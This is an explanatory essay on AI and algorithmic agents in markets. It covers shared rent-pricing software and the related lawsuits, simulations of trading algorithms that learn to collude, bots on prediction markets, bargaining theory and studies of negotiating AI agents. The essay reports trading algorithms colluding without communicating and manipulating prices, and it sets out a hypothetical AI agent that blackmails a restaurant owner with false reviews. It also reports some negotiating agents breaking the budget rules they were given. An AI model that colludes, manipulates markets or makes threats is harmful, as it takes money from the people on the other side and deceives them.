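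The estimated cost of the races is also much smaller than the loss in the Kyle example. A $10 loss on 100 shares at $50 each is 0.2% of the trade, 40 times the estimate for the races.

### Tenants and shared pricing software

People who need a home have even less freedom to leave than most liquidity traders. Since the early 2000s, American landlords have increasingly used software that recommends rents. The largest supplier is RealPage, a Texas company whose products include YieldStar, AI Revenue Management and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought in 2017. The software can outperform a tenant without being very sophisticated, because it draws on data from many buildings and the tenant sees only a few listings.

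A tenant's best defense against a high rent is to move to a competing building, but if both landlords follow recommendations from the same software, the rents may rise together, a harm distinct from adverse selection. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, call this coordination, meaning prices that maximize the landlords' joint profit, whether or not anyone agreed to them.

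Their estimates of how tenants respond to rents show why a landlord would want this. In Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, a 1% rent increase at one building typically reduces demand there by about 3.3%. If all the buildings in the market raise rents by 1%, demand falls by only about 1.3%, because tenants have fewer places to go.

Some neighborhoods come close to that second case. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found that ten property managers oversaw 70% of the apartments in one part of Seattle, and that all ten used RealPage's pricing software.

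The cost of moving also helps make many tenants captive participants. A tenant who spent $1,500 on a move to escape a $25 monthly overcharge would need five years to recover the money, even if the new building charged a fully competitive rent. The tenant would also have to know about the overcharge, and landlords don't normally explain in the lease how they set the rent.

### How large is the overcharge?

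Calder-Wang and Kim had to separate coordination from good pricing, since a landlord who reads the market well also charges more during a boom. They used archived surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies had adopted the software, and combined this with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered more than 37,000 buildings with 7.2 million apartments.

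In the first comparison, landlords who used the software during the recession of 2008 to 2010 charged lower rents and filled more of their apartments than similar landlords who didn't. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Software that reacts faster to the market would produce this pattern even without coordination.

A second comparison suggested coordination. In neighborhoods where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Faster reactions alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But higher local costs could also raise both rents and vacancies, so Calder-Wang and Kim added a third test, in ten cities.

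This test treats a rent as the landlord's cost plus a markup. Calder-Wang and Kim used their model of what tenants want to calculate the markup if each landlord maximized its own profit, and the markup if all users of the same program maximized their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the landlord's costs, one under each theory. If a theory is right, the unexplained part of its cost estimate should be unrelated to things that affect only demand and competition, such as how many similar buildings are nearby.

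For 2009 to 2017, a model of joint profit maximization fitted the data better than a model of competition among users of RealPage's own program, and among users of LRO, then a rival. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the test couldn't distinguish full coordination among all the users from competition, perhaps because the company still ran the two programs separately.

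Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $24.90 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019, or about 1.7% of the $1,431 average in the ten cities. If all of RealPage's customers coordinated, the increase would be $53.10. Across the 4.2 million apartments priced with the software, an increase of $24.90 comes to about $105 million a month. Calder-Wang and Kim give the annual total as $1.5 billion, although 12 times their monthly figure is $1.26 billion.

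The best-known estimate, from the Biden White House's Council of Economic Advisers, is higher. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost at $70 a month per apartment, or 4% of the rent, and at $3.8 billion in total for 2023. But it assumed that landlords using the software were coordinating, then calculated what that would cost. It also used averages for whole metropolitan areas. Calder-Wang and Kim tested the assumption with data on individual buildings, so theirs is the better estimate of how much the software added to rents, at least up to 2019.

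Both estimates leave out tenants in buildings that don't use the software. When some landlords raise their rents, people look elsewhere, and the other landlords can charge more too. Leaving therefore protects a tenant less than it seems to, and it makes housing slightly more expensive for the people already in the cheaper buildings.

Other economists doubt that the harm is large. Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, point out that American apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026. A building that is nearly full can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so the rival has little to gain from coordinating with it. They contrast this with German gas stations, which can always serve a few more cars. In places with two stations, pricing algorithms raised margins by about 28% when both stations used them.

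Doane and colleagues also argue that sharing vacancy data may make landlords compete harder when their rivals have empty apartments, and that better forecasts give landlords less reason to hold apartments back in the hope of a higher-paying tenant. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The argument about full buildings is plausible, and could explain why the estimated overcharge is closer to 2% than to the double-digit overcharges of a typical cartel. But coordination adds little in a full market because tenants there already have few alternatives, so the argument should not reassure them much.

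### The lawsuits and the new laws

Tenants who couldn't protect themselves by moving sued, as did the federal government and several states. None of the main cases has produced a ruling on whether the software raised rents illegally. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and reached a proposed settlement in November 2025. The settlement requires RealPage to stop using competitors' nonpublic information when its software recommends a rent, and to remove features that limit price cuts. According to Doane and colleagues, the data the software uses must be at least 12 months old, and RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

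The tenants' case ended in October 2026, when a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements with RealPage and many large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the total as $359,925,000, for people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings with a license for the software. The defendants deny the allegations. Divided among 4.2 million apartments, the fund comes to about $86 per apartment before lawyers' fees. The settlement covers about seven years, but $86 is less than four months of the overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated.

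States have settled separately with individual landlords. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* describes one settlement, in which LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay $7 million in penalties.

Some states and cities have gone further and banned this kind of software. New Jersey did so in 2026 with its FAIR Act (WHYY, *New Jersey takes aim at rent-setting algorithms used by landlords*). A ban in Rockville, Maryland, takes effect on January 1, 2027. With some exceptions, it prohibits landlords from using tools that recommend rents from recent, nonpublic data belonging to two or more landlords (MOCO Feed, *Rockville’s Updated Rental Housing Rules Take Effect Jan. 1*, 2026).

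Such laws may not survive in court. New York made it illegal for landlords to set rents using recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function", and RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which a state can restrict only if the law reasonably fits the state's goals. The judge called the decision a "close call". New York's attorney general then asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage urged it to keep the block in place, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

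## What AI traders have been shown to do to other traders

RealPage's customers all bought their pricing software from the same company, but trading algorithms may be able to reach a similar result without sharing anything. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which separate algorithms, each learning to maximize its own profit, came to trade less than competing traders would and earned more as a result.

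In the simulations, the experimenters gave the algorithms an edge by providing the value of each asset. The results therefore show what AI traders might do with an edge, but not whether they have one in real markets.

### Two algorithms in a simulated market

The simulated market is a version of Kyle's model, in which an insider hides trades among random orders. In this version, at least two algorithms act as insiders over many periods. In each period they trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and each algorithm receives the asset's exact value in advance.

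The algorithms trade against noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and "information-insensitive" investors, who buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, regardless of why it moved. These investors could be amateurs who follow chart patterns, or pension funds that buy more protection when it is cheap. A market maker sets the price, weighing the cost of holding a large position against the cost of getting the price wrong.

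The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each one keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation. A situation consists of the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry in its table:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

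Each algorithm chooses orders at random at first, then more and more often chooses the order with the highest estimate. The algorithms can't communicate and have no instructions to cooperate.

A made-up example shows what two such traders could gain by holding back. An asset normally trades at $50 but is worth $62. The price rises by $1 for every 100 shares they buy.

| How the two traders behave | Shares each buys | Price | Profit for each |
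|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximizes its own profit | 400 | $58 | $1,600 |
| They partly hold back | 350 | $57 | $1,750 |
| They act as a cartel | 300 | $56 | $1,800 |

The cartel is hard to keep together. If one trader bought 450 shares while the other stuck to 300, the price would be $57.50. The first would make $2,025 and the second only $1,350.

With little random trading and many information-insensitive investors, the simulated algorithms ended up about three-quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel (middle row of the table). Their profits were about 10% higher than if they had competed.

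It also shows that the price stops $5 short of the asset's true value under collusion, compared with $4 under competition. Dou and colleagues found that more collusion went with less accurate prices and lower liquidity, meaning the market maker had to absorb more of each random order.

### How the algorithms collude without communicating

When there is little random trading, the price reveals how much the two algorithms have bought or sold. Both place small orders as long as the last price moved only moderately. After a larger move, such as when one algorithm tries to take more than its share, both trade aggressively for about two periods, which lowers their profits, and then go back to small orders.

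The algorithms learn this pattern by trial and error. Large orders look best at first, because the other algorithm is still choosing at random. Once both regularly choose large orders, profits fall, and the algorithms lower their estimates of what those orders earn. Small orders then earn more after a moderate price move. Small orders also lead to another moderate move, so the pattern sustains itself.

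Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding unexpected random orders. An extra order equal to 0.25% of an algorithm's usual trade had no effect on what the algorithms did next. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading, as expected if the algorithms were reacting to a threshold. When they removed the last price from the algorithms' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

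This mechanism fails when there is a lot of random trading, because the last price then reveals little about the other algorithm's order. The algorithms still earn more than competitors would, because of a flaw in how they learn. An algorithm that places a large buy order just as noise traders are buying pays too much and takes a heavy loss. It then lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. A lucky gain doesn't distort its estimate for long, because the algorithm repeats the order and soon gets more typical results. Both algorithms therefore give up on large orders too early, and each earns more because the other places smaller ones.

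Another test distinguished this flaw from the price wars. The experimenters forced one algorithm to trade more for a single period, which raised its profit and lowered the other's. In the quiet market, both algorithms then traded aggressively, but in the noisy market, the other algorithm didn't react.

Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, calls the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". It also describes later simulations with algorithms that can plan ahead. After good news, these algorithms push the price above the asset's true value, then sell to traders who buy because the price has been rising. They also coordinate without communicating.

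### How far the simulations apply

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent. That is a fair point about the word, but the traders on the other side lose the same amount either way. The distinction matters more to regulators because, as Goldstein notes, they usually look for evidence of communication or intent, which these algorithms would not leave.

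A more serious doubt is whether real trading systems would behave like this. The simulated algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms also train their systems in simulated markets before using them with real money. Goldstein adds that an algorithm can't distinguish an experiment from a real market, so its behavior should carry over. That is true of an algorithm that is just a table of estimates, but the real market may still differ from the simulated one in ways that change which strategy is profitable.

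Other kinds of AI may also be worse at coordinating. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning with language models in a different setting, where investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. The Q-learning investors coordinated well. The language models differed more in their beliefs, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict.

Competition also helps. As Dou and colleagues increased the number of algorithms from two toward nine, collusion generally weakened and prices became more accurate.

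Even in the basic simulation, most of what other traders lose comes from trading against someone who knows the asset's value, and only a small part comes from collusion. In the quiet market, each of the two algorithms earned an average of about 54 units per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. If the algorithms had competed, those investors would still have lost about 98.

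Which traders lose depends on the market. In the noisy market, the information-insensitive investors lost about 88 units and the noise traders about 20. With still more random trading, the information-insensitive investors gained about 16 units because they ended up on the same side as the algorithms. As in the earlier examples, amateurs could avoid their losses by leaving, but a pension fund that left would give up its protection.

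### AI traders without private information

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) removes the advantage that the earlier simulations gave the algorithms. In its model, each human trader gets a private clue about an asset's value, such as something learned from talking to a supplier, while the AI traders get no clues and have to learn from prices alone. The results are mathematical proofs rather than simulations.

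All the AI traders end up using the rule that a perfectly rational person with no private information would use. Humans who reason fully about what prices reveal always earn more than the AI traders, because they can also learn from the price and have private information as well. They trade less on that information because they expect the AI traders to learn from the price, which leaves the AI traders less to exploit.

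The comparison is closer for naive traders, who use their own clue correctly but ignore what prices reveal about everyone else's. Let *σ* again be the standard deviation of the asset's value and *u* the standard deviation of the random orders. *H* is the amount of human traders in the market, *N* is the amount of naive ones, and *k* measures how quickly trading costs rise with the size of an order. In a market that also has fully reasoning traders:

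- If *u* > *Hσ*/(2*k*), naive traders always earn more than the AI traders.
- If *u* < *Nσ*/(2*k*), the AI traders earn more than naive traders, but only when the private clues are of middling quality.

A naive trader with very good clues knows more than anyone can learn from the price. If the clues are very poor, prices contain too little information for the AI traders to learn much. In an example where 40% of traders are AIs, 30% are naive and 30% reason fully, and *σ* and *k* are both 1, the two limits are 0.3 and 0.15. The AI traders can therefore be sure of beating naive traders at some level of clue quality only if random orders are fairly small.

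Profit per trader also falls toward zero as more AI traders use the same successful rule, because they all try to buy or sell at the same time and push the price against themselves. An AI trading program that everyone could buy would have this problem even if its first few users did well.

A naive trader with a useful clue can earn less than an AI and still profit at the expense of the noise traders, in which case the trader has no reason to leave. Goldstein expects people to stay in the market because they have sources of information that algorithms lack.

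All this assumes that the AI traders have less private information than the humans, or none. The earlier simulation paper treats a prediction extracted from public data as private information if most investors couldn't have extracted it. By that standard, an AI that reads company reports better than anyone else has private information, even if every report is public. Such an AI could combine the best clue with what it learns from prices, and the argument for why humans win would no longer apply. Its trades would again cause adverse selection, which would widen spreads and give other traders more reason to leave.

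The result also doesn't protect most ordinary investors. Someone who buys a few shares on a phone usually has no private information and doesn't work out what every price implies. Such an investor most closely resembles the model's noise traders, whose losses fund everyone else's trading profits.

### When learning traders disturb one another

AI traders can also do worse than expected because of other AI traders. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) replaces the tables used in Q-learning with neural networks, which can handle continuous prices and order sizes. Its simulated market is based on data for ten American stocks. Each AI trader divides its money between one stock and a safe asset, using only public signals and its own experience.

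Gufler and colleagues compared the AI traders with perfectly rational traders who knew how the market worked. The AI traders learned the right general behavior, such as buying more when the signals were favorable and holding back when their own orders were large enough to move the price.

But when there were many of them, the AI traders made less money than rational traders would have. Each had to try different trades to learn, and these experiments moved prices in ways unrelated to the stock. The others couldn't separate this noise from the effects of their own trades, so they expanded their positions too much when competitors arrived and cut back too little when they had more money to invest.

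This is nearly the opposite of the collusion in the earlier simulations, where the algorithms traded too little. Gufler and colleagues had ruled out collusion by giving their AI traders no information that depended on past trades. The AI traders still made prices more accurate and the market more liquid, though less than rational traders would have.

The study also gives a reason to distrust impressive results from tests on historical data. Past prices don't react to a new program's orders, and they don't reflect the experiments of other programs that would be learning at the same time.

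### When people can no longer read prices

In the models so far, a person who understood the market could in principle work out what the AI traders were doing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual conference at Jackson Hole, covers what would happen if nobody could. Brunnermeier calls this asymmetric understanding, meaning that an AI can model how people will respond but people can't model how the AI will.

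The formal definition depends on the questions at issue. One party understands the other if adding correct detail to its picture of the other would not change the answers to those questions. Understanding is asymmetric if the AI understands people's responses in this sense, while people's best picture of the AI systematically misleads them.

Under asymmetric understanding, the seller could disclose everything and the buyer still couldn't make sense of it. This differs from asymmetric information, the problem in Akerlof's used-car market, where the buyer knows what a worn gearbox is and only needs to find out whether the car has one.

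Brunnermeier's example is the 2016 match of the board game Go between Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators could see the whole board, but at first they took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake. The move later helped AlphaGo win. Once people worked out why it was good, the asymmetry disappeared.

A system can be hard to explain without causing this problem. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists didn't explain how it works until 1971. Doctors could still use it safely because its effects were stable and didn't change in response to what doctors did. An erratic trading program doesn't cause this problem either, because it doesn't understand anyone.

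People learn from prices by reasoning backward from a price change to the news behind it, so they can't extract the information a price still contains when they don't know the traders' strategy. In the earlier example, the two traders who partly held back raised the price by $7 when the asset was worth $12 more than usual. Anyone who knew their strategy could infer $12 of good news from a $7 rise. But if the traders might be competing, the same rise could mean $10.50 of good news, and if they might be a cartel, it could mean $14. If they were algorithms that plan ahead and push prices up, part of the rise might not reflect any news.

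Brunnermeier expects participation to drop faster and markets to break down earlier if prices no longer reveal what informed traders know. Less sophisticated traders might withdraw altogether or move to markets that exclude AI. Index funds would also become less attractive, because their investors rely on prices that reflect other people's research.

The paper describes a scenario. It contains no measurements and doesn't estimate how many people would leave or how quickly. Brunnermeier calls its discussion of policy speculative and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the dangers.

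The simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji suggest a milder outcome. Their market maker didn't understand the algorithms either, but it broke even by using the last 10,000 periods to estimate how orders were related to asset values. Brunnermeier would answer that such patterns can change when AI traders are retrained or adapt to new rules. How much people need to understand the algorithms therefore depends on how long the patterns last.

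### Who loses to automated accounts

Data from real stock markets can't settle these questions because they don't show which traders use which algorithms, which is one reason Goldstein gives for relying on simulations. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, offer better evidence. Polymarket, one of the largest, has public records of every trade, but they identify accounts, called wallets, rather than people. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may have several wallets and that several people may share one.

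Among Polymarket users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits, according to *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 588 million trades worth $67 billion. An earlier version of the paper found that 70.8% of all users had lost money, according to Edelstein's *Study* (2026).

BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* describes a Bloomberg News analysis in which about 5% of Polymarket wallets behaved like bots and accounted for 75% of trading volume. Together these wallets earned $131 million, most of which went to 823 users who each made more than $100,000. The less active traders together lost the same amount. Chepkova (2026) reports in *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* that more than 100,000 wallets had lost at least $1,000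 each since the start of 2025.

The bots won even though they picked the right outcome less often than ordinary traders, according to research by Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego, cited in the Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. The accounts that Della Vedova identified as ordinary traders lost tens of millions of dollars because they bought late and at bad prices.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if it wins. On average, a person who pays 80 cents per contract and wins 75% of the time loses 5 cents per contract, while a bot that pays 50 cents and wins 55% of the time gains 5 cents.

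Akey and colleagues found a similar difference in how people trade. Successful traders tended to name a price and wait for someone to accept it, much as dealers do, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer and so paid the spread. A person who wants to keep trading could avoid some of this cost by also naming a price and waiting, although a better-informed trader might then accept only the offers that are bad for the person who made them.

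"Bot" here covers anything from a simple script to a system built on a language model, so these figures don't measure the effect of AI. Most of the bots also lost money. So did the general AI models that traded real money in *Prediction Arena* (2026). From February 9 to March 9, 2026, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi, another large prediction market. On Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available contracts, they lost 1.1%. Access to a strong general model did not guarantee a profit, though one month is a short test and newer models may do better.

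### Whether the losers leave

Most people on prediction markets are speculators, who should be the first to leave a market where they lose. Many seem to know they are losing. In a survey described in Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users said they had lost money. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) found that most people on Kalshi end up trading against professionals.

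Yet automated traders have not emptied the market so far. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket's daily active users more than tripled in a year, to over 150,000, while the number of AI trading bots also surged.

This doesn't show that individual losing traders stay. If 50,000 people quit and 100,000 new ones arrive, the number of users still rises. Following the same people over time would show whether they stay, but the published figures only give totals. Akey and colleagues found that traders who did well in one month were slightly more likely to do well in the next, but they warn that this may reflect which accounts remain in the sample rather than skill. If losing traders quit, for instance, those who remained would look more skilled than they were.

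People may also have good reasons to stay. Someone who enjoys betting on elections may consider losing $20 a month a fair price for the entertainment, but someone who stays because they expect to win the money back doesn't have that reason.

In October 2026, Kiplinger's *Stop Betting on Prediction Markets* advised readers to quit, partly because they might be trading against people with AI. More than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the November midterm elections lost money, according to an analysis reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

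## Walking away from a negotiation

On an exchange or a prediction market, a person can take the price or leave it. In a negotiation, the price is not yet settled, and it depends partly on what each side would do if the talks failed. The ability to leave can therefore help even people who never use it. In economics, a party's outside option is what it gets if it leaves and does the next best thing. A good outside option limits what even a much better bargainer can take, but it often helps its owner less than one might expect.

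### Splitting $100 with a better bargainer

Suppose a translator is negotiating with a publisher's AI over a contract that would earn the two sides a total of $100 a day. The publisher earns nothing without the contract. The AI is the better bargainer, so its bargaining weight is 0.8 and the translator's is 0.2.

A standard way to predict the result is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Each side gets what it would earn during a deadlock, and they divide the rest in proportion to their weights. If *d* is what the translator earns per day during a deadlock, the translator's share is

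*d* + 0.2 × (100 − *d*)

A translator with no other income gets $20. If the translator can earn $30 a day from small jobs while there is no deal, but would have no time for them under the contract, the translator gets $30 + 0.2 × $70 = $44.

The result changes if the $30 a day comes from a rival publisher that wants a permanent commitment, because the translator must then end the talks for good to get it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set out what economists now call the outside option principle. Such an option affects the outcome only if it is worth more than its owner would get by bargaining without it. In that case, the owner gets exactly its value and the other side keeps the rest. The translator would get $20 without a rival offer, so the $30 offer raises the translator's share to $30, while a $15 offer would change nothing.

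| Value of the alternative per day | Translator's share if it is available during the talks | Translator's share if it is available only by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $15 | $32 | $20 |
| $30 | $44 | $30 |
| $60 | $68 | $60 |

To see why the answers differ, suppose the AI offers $31. A translator with small jobs can refuse and wait. Each day of waiting costs them $1 compared with accepting, while it costs the publisher $69, so the AI has good reason to raise its offer. A translator whose only alternative is the rival publisher earns nothing while waiting. They could threaten to leave unless the AI pays $44, but the AI can ignore the threat because leaving would bring in $30, which is less than it has already offered.

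Binmore and colleagues point out that the starting point in wage bargaining should be what each side receives during a strike. Savings, strike pay or a partner's salary can therefore help a worker more in a negotiation than an equally large offer from another employer.

Differences in patience alone can produce the weights. In the model that Binmore and colleagues use, the two sides take turns making offers, and a deal is worth less to both the later they reach it. If each week of delay reduces a deal's value by 4% for the translator and 1% for the publisher, and offers follow each other quickly, the translator gets one-fifth. An AI whose owner has hundreds of other contracts can be patient, whatever its skill at arguing. The model assumes two equally skilled bargainers, so using the weight to represent an AI's greater skill is a simplification.

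The principle also depends on when people can leave. In the basic model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve it. In a quick telephone deal, someone may be able to hang up as soon as the other side refuses their price. Binmore and colleagues report that this version has several equilibria, in some of which the other side believes that an offer is final and gives in.

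*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle in the laboratory and found that it predicted players' deals better than the common practice of treating every outside option as if it were income during a deadlock.

### When the alternative is another negotiation

The rival publisher in the example made a fixed offer. More often, the alternative is to bargain with someone else, who may have an equally good AI. If that AI would also hold the translator to $20, leaving seems pointless.

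Two strong AIs competing for the same deal could protect a person who would do badly against either one alone. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. Suppose one buyer values a painting at $100, the other values it at $60, and everyone is equally patient. With only the first buyer, the price would be $50. With both, the outside option principle predicts a price of $60, because the second buyer would pay almost that much rather than go without, and the first has to match it.

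Abreu and Manea also show that this protection can fail, because their model has other equilibria with prices anywhere from $50 to $100. The price can stay at $50 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed round of talks, since neither buyer then risks much by disagreeing. A second buyer therefore helps only if the first believes the seller would turn to the second. Two buyers who use the same software to set their offers, as many landlords do to set rents, might not compete at all.

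### Refusing to respond to threats

A party that can't get more by offering a deal may try a threat instead. Being free to refuse does little for someone who has already received a blackmail demand, but a known policy of refusing can remove the incentive to make the threat.

Suppose an AI agent threatens to post hundreds of false reviews of a restaurant unless the owner pays $1,000. Write *p* for the chance that an owner pays, *D* for the payment, and *g* for what the blackmailer gains or loses by posting the reviews. If the blackmailer always carries out the threat when an owner refuses, the average profit is

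*pD* + (1 − *p*)*g*

If posting the reviews costs $50 and half of all owners pay, the blackmailer makes an average of $475 per threat. If everyone knows that no owner pays, the blackmailer loses $50 on each threat carried out and gains nothing by bluffing.

This works because carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. Daniel Ellsberg, then a military strategist, argued in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), that the threatener would generally prefer not to follow through, so the difficulty is persuading the victim that it will.

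The economist Thomas Schelling described ways to make refusal believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A forum post, *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, quotes several of them. A firm that hires a collection agency to recover money it is owed makes itself unavailable to debtors who might plead or threaten. A restaurant owner could similarly have a filter delete every message from unknown senders, including a blackmailer's threats to post bad reviews. The blackmailer has to know about the filter, however, or it may post the reviews after getting no answer.

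Schelling also noted that a severe and certain legal penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims, because blackmailers can verify that victims have a reason to refuse. The law leaves anyone who is threatened anyway worse off, since they must now choose between the penalty for paying and the harm from refusing.

Refusal fails if the blackmailer profits from carrying out the threat. If a competing restaurant would pay $200 for the reviews, posting them earns the blackmailer $150 after costs, so it will post them even if nobody pays to prevent it. Reputation can also make carrying out a threat profitable. A blackmailer that loses $50 by punishing one owner may gain far more if ten others hear about it and pay. An AI that could take what it wanted would not need to make threats.

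Refusal can also fail if the blackmailer can prove they are committed to the threat. Suppose a program will post the reviews at midnight unless it receives the money, and nobody can stop it. An owner who expects to lose $5,000 in business is now better off paying. The refusal policy would have helped only if the blackmailer had known about it before starting the program. A reader's comment on the forum post compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who rips out their steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if the other has already done the same, the cars crash.

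Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can often commit to a final offer, because the other side can dismiss it as bluster. An AI could be more convincing if the other side could inspect its program and see that the AI can't back down. A program that refused to give in to threats on a person's behalf could be more convincing in the same way.

### Bad deals that people don't notice

An outside option protects people only if they compare it with the deal they are offered. Anthropic's Project Deal, the office marketplace described earlier, tested how well people judge deals that an AI made for them.

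Claude first interviewed each participant, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and posted items, haggled and closed deals without asking its owner. Anthropic had the employees exchange goods for only one of the four markets, the one where every agent used Opus, the stronger model. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

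In the two markets that mixed Opus with the weaker Haiku, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals on average. For items that Opus sold in one market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The smaller price advantages reported earlier come from a model of prices across all four markets. Even these may be slightly too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

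People with the weaker agent rated their deals as no less fair and were only slightly less satisfied with them. The gap in satisfaction was 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. Before the survey, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets, which ordinary customers wouldn't see, but didn't tell them which model had represented them. Someone who saw only the $38 sale would have had even less reason to suspect that a better agent could have got $65.

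People do not walk away from a deal if they don't know it is bad. The evidence for this is limited, because only 61 of the 69 participants started the survey and 52 finished it. The participants were all Anthropic employees trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. People may examine a deal with a stranger more carefully.

Leaving might not have been the right response anyway. If nobody else wanted the broken bike, $38 was better than no sale. The seller got $27 less than Opus achieved, but only a better agent or a better offer could have recovered the difference. Being able to leave keeps a person from ending up worse off than their outside option, but it doesn't get them a good share of any value the deal creates above that.

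### Larger tests of unequal agents

Two larger studies had AI agents negotiate with each other in simulated deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on a sample of real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The study compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model.

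Weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, and weak buyers paid about 2% more. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so homes must have influenced these percentages far more than phones did.

Some agents also failed to walk away when they should have. Zhu and colleagues told the buyers to reject any price above their budget, but a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke this rule in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Other buyers revealed a generous budget early, then agreed when the seller asked for more than the retail price. Some kept haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until they reached the 30-round limit.

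Larger budgets also made the agents less demanding. When the budget was at or above the retail price, buyers tended to accept the first offer they could afford. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budgets that produced the weakest and the strongest bargaining.

These models are old by late 2026. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, most of them newer. A supplier and a retailer had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. They had up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

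The stronger of two OpenAI models earned more as the seller. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made only $680 when the roles were reversed. As the seller, GPT-5.2 also held out slightly longer before agreeing.

Across companies, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it negotiated. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, taking 67% of the joint profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller against the other companies' top models. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, took only 27% as a seller. Someone who picks an agent from a general ranking of AI models might therefore get a poor negotiator.

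Patience had the largest effect on how the agents split the profit. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from delay. In negotiations between copies of the same model, buyers got 71% of the profit when the seller was much less patient and 40% when the buyer was. Bargaining theory predicted about 91% and 13%. The experiment explained only about 15% of the total variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

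The study is also a clear test of whether agents leave when they should. An agent that made no deal earned exactly zero, so any contract that lost money was worse than no contract, and Liang and Xu instructed the agents to reject such contracts. In negotiations between copies of the weakest models, one side still accepted a loss in 19.2% of cases. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. Most of the errors came from buyers who overestimated what they would earn by reselling the goods.

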